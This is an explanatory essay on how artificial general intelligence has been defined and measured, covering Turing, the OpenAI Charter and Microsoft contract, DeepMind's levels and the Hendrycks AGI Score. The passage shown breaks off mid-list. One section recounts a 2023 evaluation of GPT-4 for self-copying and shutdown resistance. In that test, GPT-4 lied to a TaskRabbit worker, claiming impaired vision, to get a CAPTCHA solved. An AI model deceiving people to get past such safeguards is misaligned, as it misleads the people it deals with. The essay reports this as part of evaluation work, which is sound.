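# Artificial general intelligence: competing definitions, claims of progress, and the lack of learning after deployment

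## Where the term comes from and how current AI models are made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence as broadly capable as a human. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies have made it their goal but have no shared test for it. Researchers disagree about which human abilities matter, which humans to compare AI with, and whether to measure test scores, paid work or speed of learning. Kahn (2026) writes in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that some computer scientists avoid the term because nobody can define or measure it, while others suspect that companies like it for that reason.

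### From Turing's question to "AGI"

The British mathematician Alan Turing began the modern discussion by asking, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), whether machines can think. He objected that an answer based on the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to an opinion poll, so he proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The typed format kept looks and strength out of the contest and let the interrogator raise almost any subject. This freedom made the game a test of general ability.

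Turing saw that the game could be unfair to machines, since a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and lose. He claimed only that this wouldn't matter if some machine did play well. But programs with few abilities can also do well. Kahn gives two examples. Eliza, a chatbot from the mid-1960s, played a psychotherapist by following hard-coded rules and still convinced some users that it understood them. Eugene Goostman, another chatbot, won a live Turing test competition in 2014. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more careful three-party version in 2025, and their judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. This result is evidence of how well the model converses, but it leaves open what else the model can do.

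The closing pages of Turing's paper are more directly relevant to AGI. In them he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write an adult mind by hand, but he thought it more sensible to write a simple "child machine" and educate it. Learning was therefore part of the idea from the start, though as a way to produce the finished mind.

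Researchers of the next generation spoke of human-level AI, or of machines that could do human work, and they expected it soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That did not happen, and by the 1990s many researchers had grown wary of the phrase "human level" and made their careers on separate problems such as speech recognition. People now call the systems built for such problems narrow AI, meaning that each does one kind of task and its skill does not carry over to others. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of possible moves, could not have played draughts without a new program.

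The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" dates from the same year, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, prepared the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each make an arms race between equal powers unstable. By advanced AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or work as a brain does, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. His definition combines comparison with the brain, acquiring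 knowledge and replacing workers, and much of the later argument is about which of these to keep.

Hardly anyone noticed the paper. The term spread from a second, independent coinage, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* In about 2002, he and fellow researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not especially fond of it but found the alternatives worse. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, implied that existing systems were "weak", a word that did not fit Deep Blue. It also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the view that a suitable program would really have a mind.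 Goertzel gives 2005 as the book's publication year, though bibliographies usually give 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after Legg's suggestion.

Goertzel acknowledges that the name has weaknesses. He writes that no real system will be totally general, because each will handle some kinds of problem better than others, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. The book's definition was also vague. As Kahn quotes it, an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve new ones that it did not know about when it was created. Kahn asks what a reasonable degree is, and which problems count. This vagueness did little harm to a research community that wanted to set itself apart from narrow AI, but it became more awkward once companies adopted the term. Legg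 co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and put AGI on the front page of its first business plan. OpenAI took AGI as its mission in 2015, and its 2018 charter defined the term in relation to economically valuable work.

### From training to use

Most current claims about AGI concern large language models or systems built around them. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. The function's numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities and hold whatever the model has learned. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights, a number Bennett (2025) cites in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* to show how fast models had grown. At two bytes each, those weights would fill a 350-gigabyte file.

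The weights start out as random numbers, and pretraining gives them useful values. The developer collects a vast body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network then has to predict each token from the ones before it. Its penalty for each prediction, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(next token | earlier tokens)

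Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and after processing the first five words the network gives "France" a probability of 0.2. The loss is about 1.61. If it had given 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.69. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to more text. For a large model, this continues over trillions of tokens.

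Bennett classes this kind of training as approximation, in which the program changes the parameters until the relation between inputs and outputs comes close to the one in the training data. He considers the method's need for so many examples a serious drawback. Its breadth, however, took almost no extra effort to achieve. The training text contains recipes, proofs, legal judgments and computer programs, and a network that predicts all of them well has to learn something of each. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and it could write both essays and code. The old contrast with narrow AI is therefore of little help in classifying current models. A current language model is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but breadth alone does not show that it matches a person in all areas.

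Pretraining trains a model to continue text rather than to answer questions or complete tasks. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a score guides the changes to its weights. For a programming problem, the model might write sixteen solutions, of which four pass an automatic checker's tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token choices in those four solutions more probable and those in the other twelve less probable. Where no automatic check exists, as with the tone of a letter, the score may come from human judgments or from a second model trained to predict them.

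Turing had already considered teaching a machine by reward and punishment. He saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can receive no more information than the rewards and punishments carry. A pass or fail on a long program carries at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining supplies a correct answer at every token. Turing proposed that the teacher also give instructions in a language. Current practice is similar in that networks learn mostly through pretraining, and reinforcement learning is applied once they can already produce a fair number of successful attempts to reward.

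When training ends, the developer fixes the weights and releases the model. The period of use that follows is called deployment. Every user of a given version normally reaches a copy of the same weights, and using the model does not change them. Gubrud pointed out an advantage of copying in 1997: manufacturers could copy such a machine without putting each copy through a 20-year education. The drawback is that a copy used for a year to answer questions about one firm's accounts still has the same weights at the end. The developer may use records of such work to train a later version, but that requires another round of training and another release.

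The model can still adapt within a conversation. The software around it assembles a text from the developer's instructions, any documents and all the messages so far. The model processes this text and produces one token, the software adds that token to the end, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, and current ones commonly hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. If a user explains that a client spells her name "Katharyn", the model can follow the correction while the message stays in the window. Researchers call this in-context learning. The correction is lost in a new conversation unless software has stored it and puts it back into the text.

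### Agents, benchmarks and harnesses

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with the help of tools. The model writes a command, such as an instruction to open a web page. A program carries out the command and adds the result to the context window, and the model then writes the next command. In an early example, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested GPT-4 around its release in 2023. Calderonio (2025) recounts in *The Start Button Problem* that the testers gave GPT-4 a cloud server, a browser and the means to run code, and looked for an ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. They did not find this ability. During the tests, GPT-4 hired a worker through the TaskRabbit website to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with impaired vision,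 and the worker solved the puzzle.

On Calderonio's reading of the literature, an AGI needs generality and agency. He takes this episode as an illustration of both, and even as a pass in the Turing test. That seems generous, because by his own account the testers had suggested TaskRabbit and prompted the model again when the worker grew suspicious. A worker who asks one passing question is also a much weaker examiner than Turing's interrogator, who may ask anything and whose only job is to tell the machine from the human. The episode does show that what a model can do depends heavily on the tools and hints people give it.

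Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI, created by the machine learning researcher François Chollet, is one of the best known. In its original version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by reflecting a shape or filling in an enclosed area. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The score is the share of tasks solved.

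That score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test. Suppose two teams give the same model the same grid puzzles. One team's harness shows the model the examples and accepts its first answer. The other team's harness lets the model write a small program for a possible rule, runs it on the example pairs, reports any mismatch and allows another try. The second team will probably report a higher score, although the weights are identical. One speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most recent progress has come from sources other than scale, and described the harness as a form of classical AI made up of loops, conditional statements and Python interpreters. A benchmark score cannot confirm or refute that argument because it measures the model and the harness together.

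Bennett writes the outcome of running an AI system as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware it runs on, and f₃ is the environment, including the people who decide whether the software has succeeded. A change in f₂ or f₃ can alter the outcome while f₁ stays the same, so he concludes that making claims about the outcome from the software alone is pointless. Bennett is writing about hardware and bodies, but the same reasoning applies if f₁ is the model's weights, f₂ is the harness, and f₃ is the benchmark with its scoring rule.

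Judging how close AGI is raises three questions. The first is what would count as AGI, since Gubrud, Legg and Goertzel provided a name and some loose descriptions that laboratories, psychologists and forecasters have since made specific in different ways. The second is whether a system that stops learning at release can qualify. The definition in Goertzel's book requires learning after creation, but a model with fixed weights can learn only within its context window. The third is how outsiders can check claims of progress, such as those made for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, if the results depend on the harness and the scoring as well as on the model.

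## Definitions based on work and profit

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This keeps only the part of Gubrud's definition about replacing human workers. Testing whether a system meets OpenAI's definition would require someone to list the work, choose the people to compare the system with, measure both and announce the result, but OpenAI did not assign anyone to do any of this.

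The gap matters because OpenAI has made a promise that depends on the definition. It has committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Estimating that chance requires first deciding what would count as success.

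### The Charter definition word by word

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much help a system may have. Suppose a bookkeeping task takes 20 steps and an AI gets each step right 95% of the time. If an accountant checks every step and corrects the mistakes, nearly every task is done properly. If nobody checks and one mistake spoils the result, the AI completes only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its tasks properly. At 99% per step, it would complete about 82%. A firm might buy the 95% system and keep the accountant, but it would be unclear whether that system was highly autonomous.

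The plural "systems" in OpenAI's definition could include a collection of specialised programs, such as one that translates and another that reads X-rays, which together cover most work even though none of them is general. OpenAI may have meant nothing by the plural, but a definition of general intelligence ought to exclude such a collection.

"Outperform humans" could mean doing better than the average adult, the average person in the job or the best in the profession. In a field like heart surgery, these standards are very different. It is also unclear what counts as better, since a translation program may make slightly more mistakes than a professional but cost a thousandth as much. Another ambiguity is whether the humans can use AI themselves. An accountant who uses AI may do better than the same AI alone, in which case every improvement in the AI also improves the performance it has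 to beat.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but OpenAI did not specify whether to measure by jobs or by wages. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, in which forty do office work for $90,000 a year each and sixty do physical work for $40,000. An AI that outperforms all the office workers but cannot do physical work would cover 40% of the jobs and 60% of the wages, so it would meet the definition only if "most" refers to wages. OpenAI's definition does not mention physical work, so in this example the choice of measure determines whether AGI requires robots.

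OpenAI has also described AGI without mentioning work or autonomy. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on its website, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In an April 2025 court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) wrote of "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". A system that gave brilliant advice but could carry out none of it might meet the website's definition and fail the Charter's. These descriptions may only be shorthand for readers who don't need the full wording, but a company that announces AGI should specify which definition it means.

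### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) traces the arrangement from that announcement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the arrangement's central term, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

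The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's court case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract used almost the same words as the Charter, but referred to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular. The singular excludes a collection of specialised programs. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Nolan's *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (2025). OpenAI was therefore judging its own work, and deciding that it had reached AGI would have freed it from its largest partner's claims.

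A later agreement, made in 2023, reportedly added a profit requirement. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the older wording about outperforming humans, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

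The $100 billion threshold was the sum of the caps that OpenAI then placed on its early investors' earnings. With lower caps, the same software would have qualified as AGI sooner. The threshold was most likely meant to ensure that investors got their money before their rights lapsed. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion.

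Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A narrow product can be enormously profitable if it has enough customers and few competitors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, with most of its revenue coming from advertising, and nobody took this as proof of AGI. A general system could also make little money. If five companies released equally capable general systems in the same month, competition could push prices down to the cost of running them and leave little profit for anyone. If a system had to meet both the profit condition and the older one about human work, the narrow product would not qualify, but neither would a general system that made no money.

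The profit figure would also have been harder to check than it looks. The reported condition concerned the ability to generate profits, so someone would have had to forecast them from prices, costs and demand over many years, rather than add up profits already earned. OpenAI was losing money when the report appeared and did not expect an annual profit before 2029, according to The Decoder.

On 28 October 2025 the companies changed who decides. OpenAI (2025) announced in a joint statement with Microsoft that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The companies named no members in the statement and described no test for the panel to apply. The panel also had no announced power to act on its own: OpenAI would have to declare AGI first. The following terms depended on AGI or on the panel's verdict:

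| Term | Effect of AGI under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Stop once the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Stop once the panel verifies AGI, or in 2030 if that comes first |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and exclusive sale of OpenAI's API on its Azure cloud | Last until AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Continue through 2032, including for models made after AGI |

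OpenAI still had reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had reason to object, which probably explains the panel. But Microsoft no longer faced its largest danger, because under the term in the last line of the table it would keep the models and products in either case.

In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining it, had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement, and Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion, which Reuters could not verify, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs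 through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read it the same way. That seems right for the payments and exclusivity, though the companies did not say so plainly. Their April announcement does not mention AGI, the expert panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, so it is unclear whether the panel still has a function. The companies cited greater predictability as a benefit of the amendment. A date and a cap are easier to enforce than a verdict on whether a machine outperforms humans.

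OpenAI's leaders have meanwhile turned to a narrower goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and intend to "define what that means" when the time comes. Because research is one occupation, an examiner could compare the system with people who do it, but success would not directly show how well the system does most other work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the company's April 2026 principles as also putting less weight on AGI than the Charter did.

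### The billion-dollar company

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed another test based on money to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. An AI would count as AGI if it could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang accepted the test and said AGI was already here, pointing out that Fridman had not required the company to last. He suggested that an agent might make a simple app that huge numbers of people paid for briefly before the business folded. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

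The test has some merit. Building a company means choosing a product, making it, finding customers and dealing with complaints, and a developer can't easily prepare a model for all of this by training it on past exam questions. Success would also be public. But Huang described a company that could exist and named none that an AI had built, so he was predicting that an AI could pass the test, not reporting that one had.

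Even a real company would be hard to interpret as evidence of general intelligence. Investors would decide whether it passed, because they set its value by guessing at future earnings, and their guesses change with fashion. The product could also be narrow. Instagram had 13 employees and one photo-sharing app when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. An agent could also succeed by luck. If 100,000 agents each tried independently with a one in 100,000 chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and people would hear about the winner. Failure would be almost no evidence against general intelligence, because almost no human founder passes this test either.

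Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed a smaller version in 2023, in which an AI would get $100,000 and try to turn it into $1 million. Since the starting sum is fixed and modest, a tester could run many trials, count the failures and give human entrepreneurs the same amount for comparison. This would be a much better experiment, but it would still test the ability to make money.

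### Slow adoption and changing work

Tests based on economic results can also recognize AGI late, because firms can take decades to use a technology they already have. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Factory owners had buildings designed around steam engines and gained little until they rearranged the work. Licensing laws, liability, old software and managers' distrust could similarly delay the use of an AI able to do most office work. Someone watching wages or profits would date AGI to the end of that process, perhaps long after the ability existed.

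The delay would be longest under a test based on economic growth. In a February 2025 podcast, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed the idea of companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone and suggested that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. Growth that fast would strongly suggest that something had changed, but its absence would be weak evidence about what AI can do. A count of replaced workers can also overstate AI's ability, because a company may replace its telephone staff with a chatbot that is worse but cheaper.

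Work also changes as machines take it over. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. If the jobs of 1800 were the benchmark, machines would have taken over most human work long ago, yet people are still employed, mostly in jobs that hardly anyone was paid to do then.

This affects the Charter definition. Suppose customers spend $60 on writing and bookkeeping and $40 on nursing and plumbing. An AI then does all the writing and bookkeeping better than people, at a tenth of the price. If customers buy the same amount as before, they now spend $6 on that work and $40 on the rest. The AI's share of economically valuable work has fallen from 60% to 13%, though its abilities are the same. (If the low price led customers to buy ten times as much, the share would stay at 60%.) An examiner who updates the list of work every year could therefore keep finding that AI has not reached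 "most" of it. Fixing the list at, say, the jobs and prices of 2018 would avoid this, but the test would gradually come to measure AI against an economy that no longer exists.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, tried to avoid several of these problems in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They wanted to measure what a system can do, whether or not it has been deployed, and argued that requiring deployment would introduce legal and social obstacles unrelated to ability. They also objected that the Charter's focus on economic value leaves out abilities that are hard to price, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence.

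"Levels of AGI" replaces the single threshold with a grid. Its rows give levels of performance, mostly as a percentile of skilled adults, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples come from the paper and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None by AI | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
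| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

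Deep Blue's place near the bottom of the narrow column thus does not imply that it was close to AGI. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what many people had meant by "AGI". A system at this level must do at least as well as the median skilled adult at most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it may be far better at some.

This is a higher bar than "median" suggests, because the grid compares a system with a different group of skilled people for each task. A typical accountant matches the median accountant, but not also the median translator, programmer and tax lawyer. Few people, if any, would qualify as Competent across the whole range, even though "human-level" suggests a comparison with one person.

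Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from AI as a tool, through consultant and collaborator, to fully autonomous agent. This seems an improvement on the Charter. If a hospital requires a doctor to approve every prescription an AI writes, it limits the AI's autonomy without making it less capable. They also exclude physical tasks from the requirement for generality, so a system could reach Competent AGI without a robot body and do almost none of the work in cooking, building and nursing.

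Morris and colleagues require a general system to handle metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. They do not specify how long a new skill must last. A language model that has just read the rules of an unfamiliar card game might pass a test on the game in the same conversation but fail it in the next.

The grid cannot yet be used as a test. Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks to a future benchmark, which they thought would have to keep growing as people found new tasks. They also left open how many tasks a system could fail and still qualify for its level.

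## Definitions based on human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of tasks, which Google DeepMind's grid lacked. It adapts tasks that psychologists have developed over more than a century to measure people's mental abilities, and uses them to give AI systems an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult", and counts a score of 100% as AGI.

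The 33 authors include both Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of it who has also proposed his own criteria for AGI. Another author, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the score. The score excludes physical skills and specialised job knowledge, and the authors do not offer it as a predictor of which jobs AI will automate.

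### From intelligence tests to an AGI Score

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on giving many tests to many people and finding which scores rise and fall together. People who can remember long strings of digits, for example, also tend to remember long lists of words. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find a small number of underlying abilities that would account for such correlations. The resulting hierarchy has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as holding a string of digits in mind.

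Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten components from the broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. The scores below are out of 10, so their sum is the AGI Score.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, everyday facts | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions about a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
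| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out the rule behind a new pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a short list, recalling a set of images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
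| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the 30 points that separate the two models come from vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 scored nothing. Another 13 come from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5's scores are also uneven within individual abilities. In hearing, it earned all four points for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgment. In speed, it earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic but failed the other seven tests, which include reaction time and moving a pointer.

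The AGI Score is a marking scheme rather than a fixed benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, suggest some existing tests, and invite others to grade systems with the best tests available. Many points depend on a pass mark. For instance, a model earns a point for physics if it gets the top grade in two American examinations for advanced school pupils. Avoiding invented facts is worth four points, and requires the model to answer fewer than 5% of the questions on the SimpleQA test falsely, without searching the internet. A model whose error rate fell from 40% to 6% would therefore gain nothing, while a further fall to 4% could earn it all four points.

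The pass marks also make 100% a higher bar than the definition suggests. Full marks for inferring rules require a score in the top tenth of people on Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything they test, and that a college degree would not guarantee that score. They gave no score for an actual well-educated adult, and that comparison would have made 57% much easier to interpret.

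### The zero for long-term memory

The ability to store new long-term memories is worth ten points: four for linking separate pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. The tester shows the AI something and ends the session. After the AI has had the equivalent of two days or a week of other experiences, the tester asks about it in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off.

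In one task, the AI must name faces it saw two days earlier. In another, it reads a 3,000-word story and later explains the characters' motives. In a third, a user mentions that he now weighs 160 pounds instead of 155, then asks a week later for his body mass index without repeating his weight. Most people would fail some of the tasks, such as recalling at least 90% of a list of up to 20 words after two days, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 got no points for the easier ones either.

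A model on its own will always get this result, because its weights stay fixed and each new session starts with an empty context window. The result is less certain for a product like ChatGPT, which can save notes about a user and put them into later conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify whether these notes count as an external tool. If a tester allowed them, a model with fixed weights could presumably pass the body-mass task.

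Hendrycks and colleagues would probably regard this as one of the "capability contortions" they warn about, in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. Developers can put an entire codebase into a long context window, or use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and inserts the relevant passages into the prompt. The first method uses working memory in place of lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues object that it is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and will not scale to tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They argue that retrieval hides two weaknesses: the model's unreliable access to information already in its weights, and its lack of a memory that changes with experience. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the score, gives the example of a household robot that cannot remember which plants it watered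 last week.

The robot could solve that problem by keeping a written log. A log would help less if the robot had to get better at judging when a plant looks dry, because that skill is hard to put into words. The AGI Score mostly tests memory for facts, stories and stated procedures, which written notes can hold quite well. It is therefore weakest at testing the skills that most require learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue for their claim about weeks of context but report no experiment comparing a long context or a store of notes with lasting memory on the same task.

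On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no official score for any model released since. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected most of the remaining progress to come from ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's 32 co-authors, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028. His forecast depends on progress on memory storage, because a system can reach 95% only if it gets at least five of the ten points in that category.

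### What a single score hides

The equal weights have no empirical basis, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other choices could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of knowledge, literacy and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 66%. Doubling the weight of the three memory abilities instead would lower it to 50%. GPT-4 would not outscore GPT-5 under any weights, because GPT-5 does at least as well in all ten abilities. The weights affect how far away AGI appears to be, but not what counts as AGI, since a system with full marks in every ability scores 100% under any weights.

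Adding up the scores causes a more serious problem. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would get 90%, which sounds close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

The generalised mean is a way to make imbalance count against a system. If sᵢ is the score in ability i, from 0 to 1, and there are n abilities, then

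M_p = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give weak scores more influence. For example, a system that scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another gets 0.5 at p = 1. As p approaches 0, its M_p approaches the geometric mean, which is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.3. At p = −1, its M_p is 0.18. A system that scores 0.5 on both abilities gets 0.5 at every value of p.

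GPT-5's ten scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. At p = 1 their mean is 0.57. At p = 0.5, the square roots average about 0.70, and squaring this gives 0.49. At p = 0.1, M_p is only 0.20, and it goes to 0 as p approaches 0 because the memory score is zero. When p is tiny, each of the nine positive scores raised to the power p is close to 1, while the zero remains 0, so the average of all ten is close to 0.9. The formula then raises this average to the power 1/p, which is 100 at p = 0.01, and 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003.

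Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, built a measure on this idea. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and that the ordinary average wrongly lets excellence in one make up for failure in another. Since no single p is obviously correct, he takes the average of M_p over all values from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

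GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, so some of his intermediate figures are slightly higher than those above.

Fourati's range for p is a compromise. With p far below −1, the result is almost the same as the lowest score, so a developer could improve the other nine abilities and see almost no change. He considers p = 1 too lenient. The choice of range has a large effect, since averaging over p from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45%. Fourati also replaces every zero score with one millionth, because a negative p would otherwise require division by zero. He describes this number as too small to affect the results, but it is why he reports 16% for GPT-5 at p = 0, where the true value is zero. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31%. The final score is less sensitive to the replacement, and would be about 22% without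 it.

Fourati's measure depends mostly on whether any ability scores zero. He considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% in memory storage instead of zero. Its AGI Score would rise by only three points, but its coherence score would rise from 24% to roughly 55%. It is hard to believe that answering a few questions about last week's conversations correctly would take a system from a quarter of the way to AGI to more than half.

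GPT-5's zero also depends on how psychologists divide memory. Earlier versions of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 on that ability, with no zero in its profile and a geometric mean of about 54%.

Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, where the model scored roughly 10% or 18%, depending on the version. For GPT-4 he uses a different benchmark. These comparisons are weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are not on the same scale. The puzzles also require no memory from one session to the next, so the results cannot show how heavily a lack of such memory should count.

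### Google DeepMind's cognitive taxonomy

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with a method that avoids a total altogether. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, who include Legg and Morris from the earlier "Levels of AGI" paper, objected that existing efforts, Hendrycks's among them, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They drew up their own list of ten faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic:

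- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
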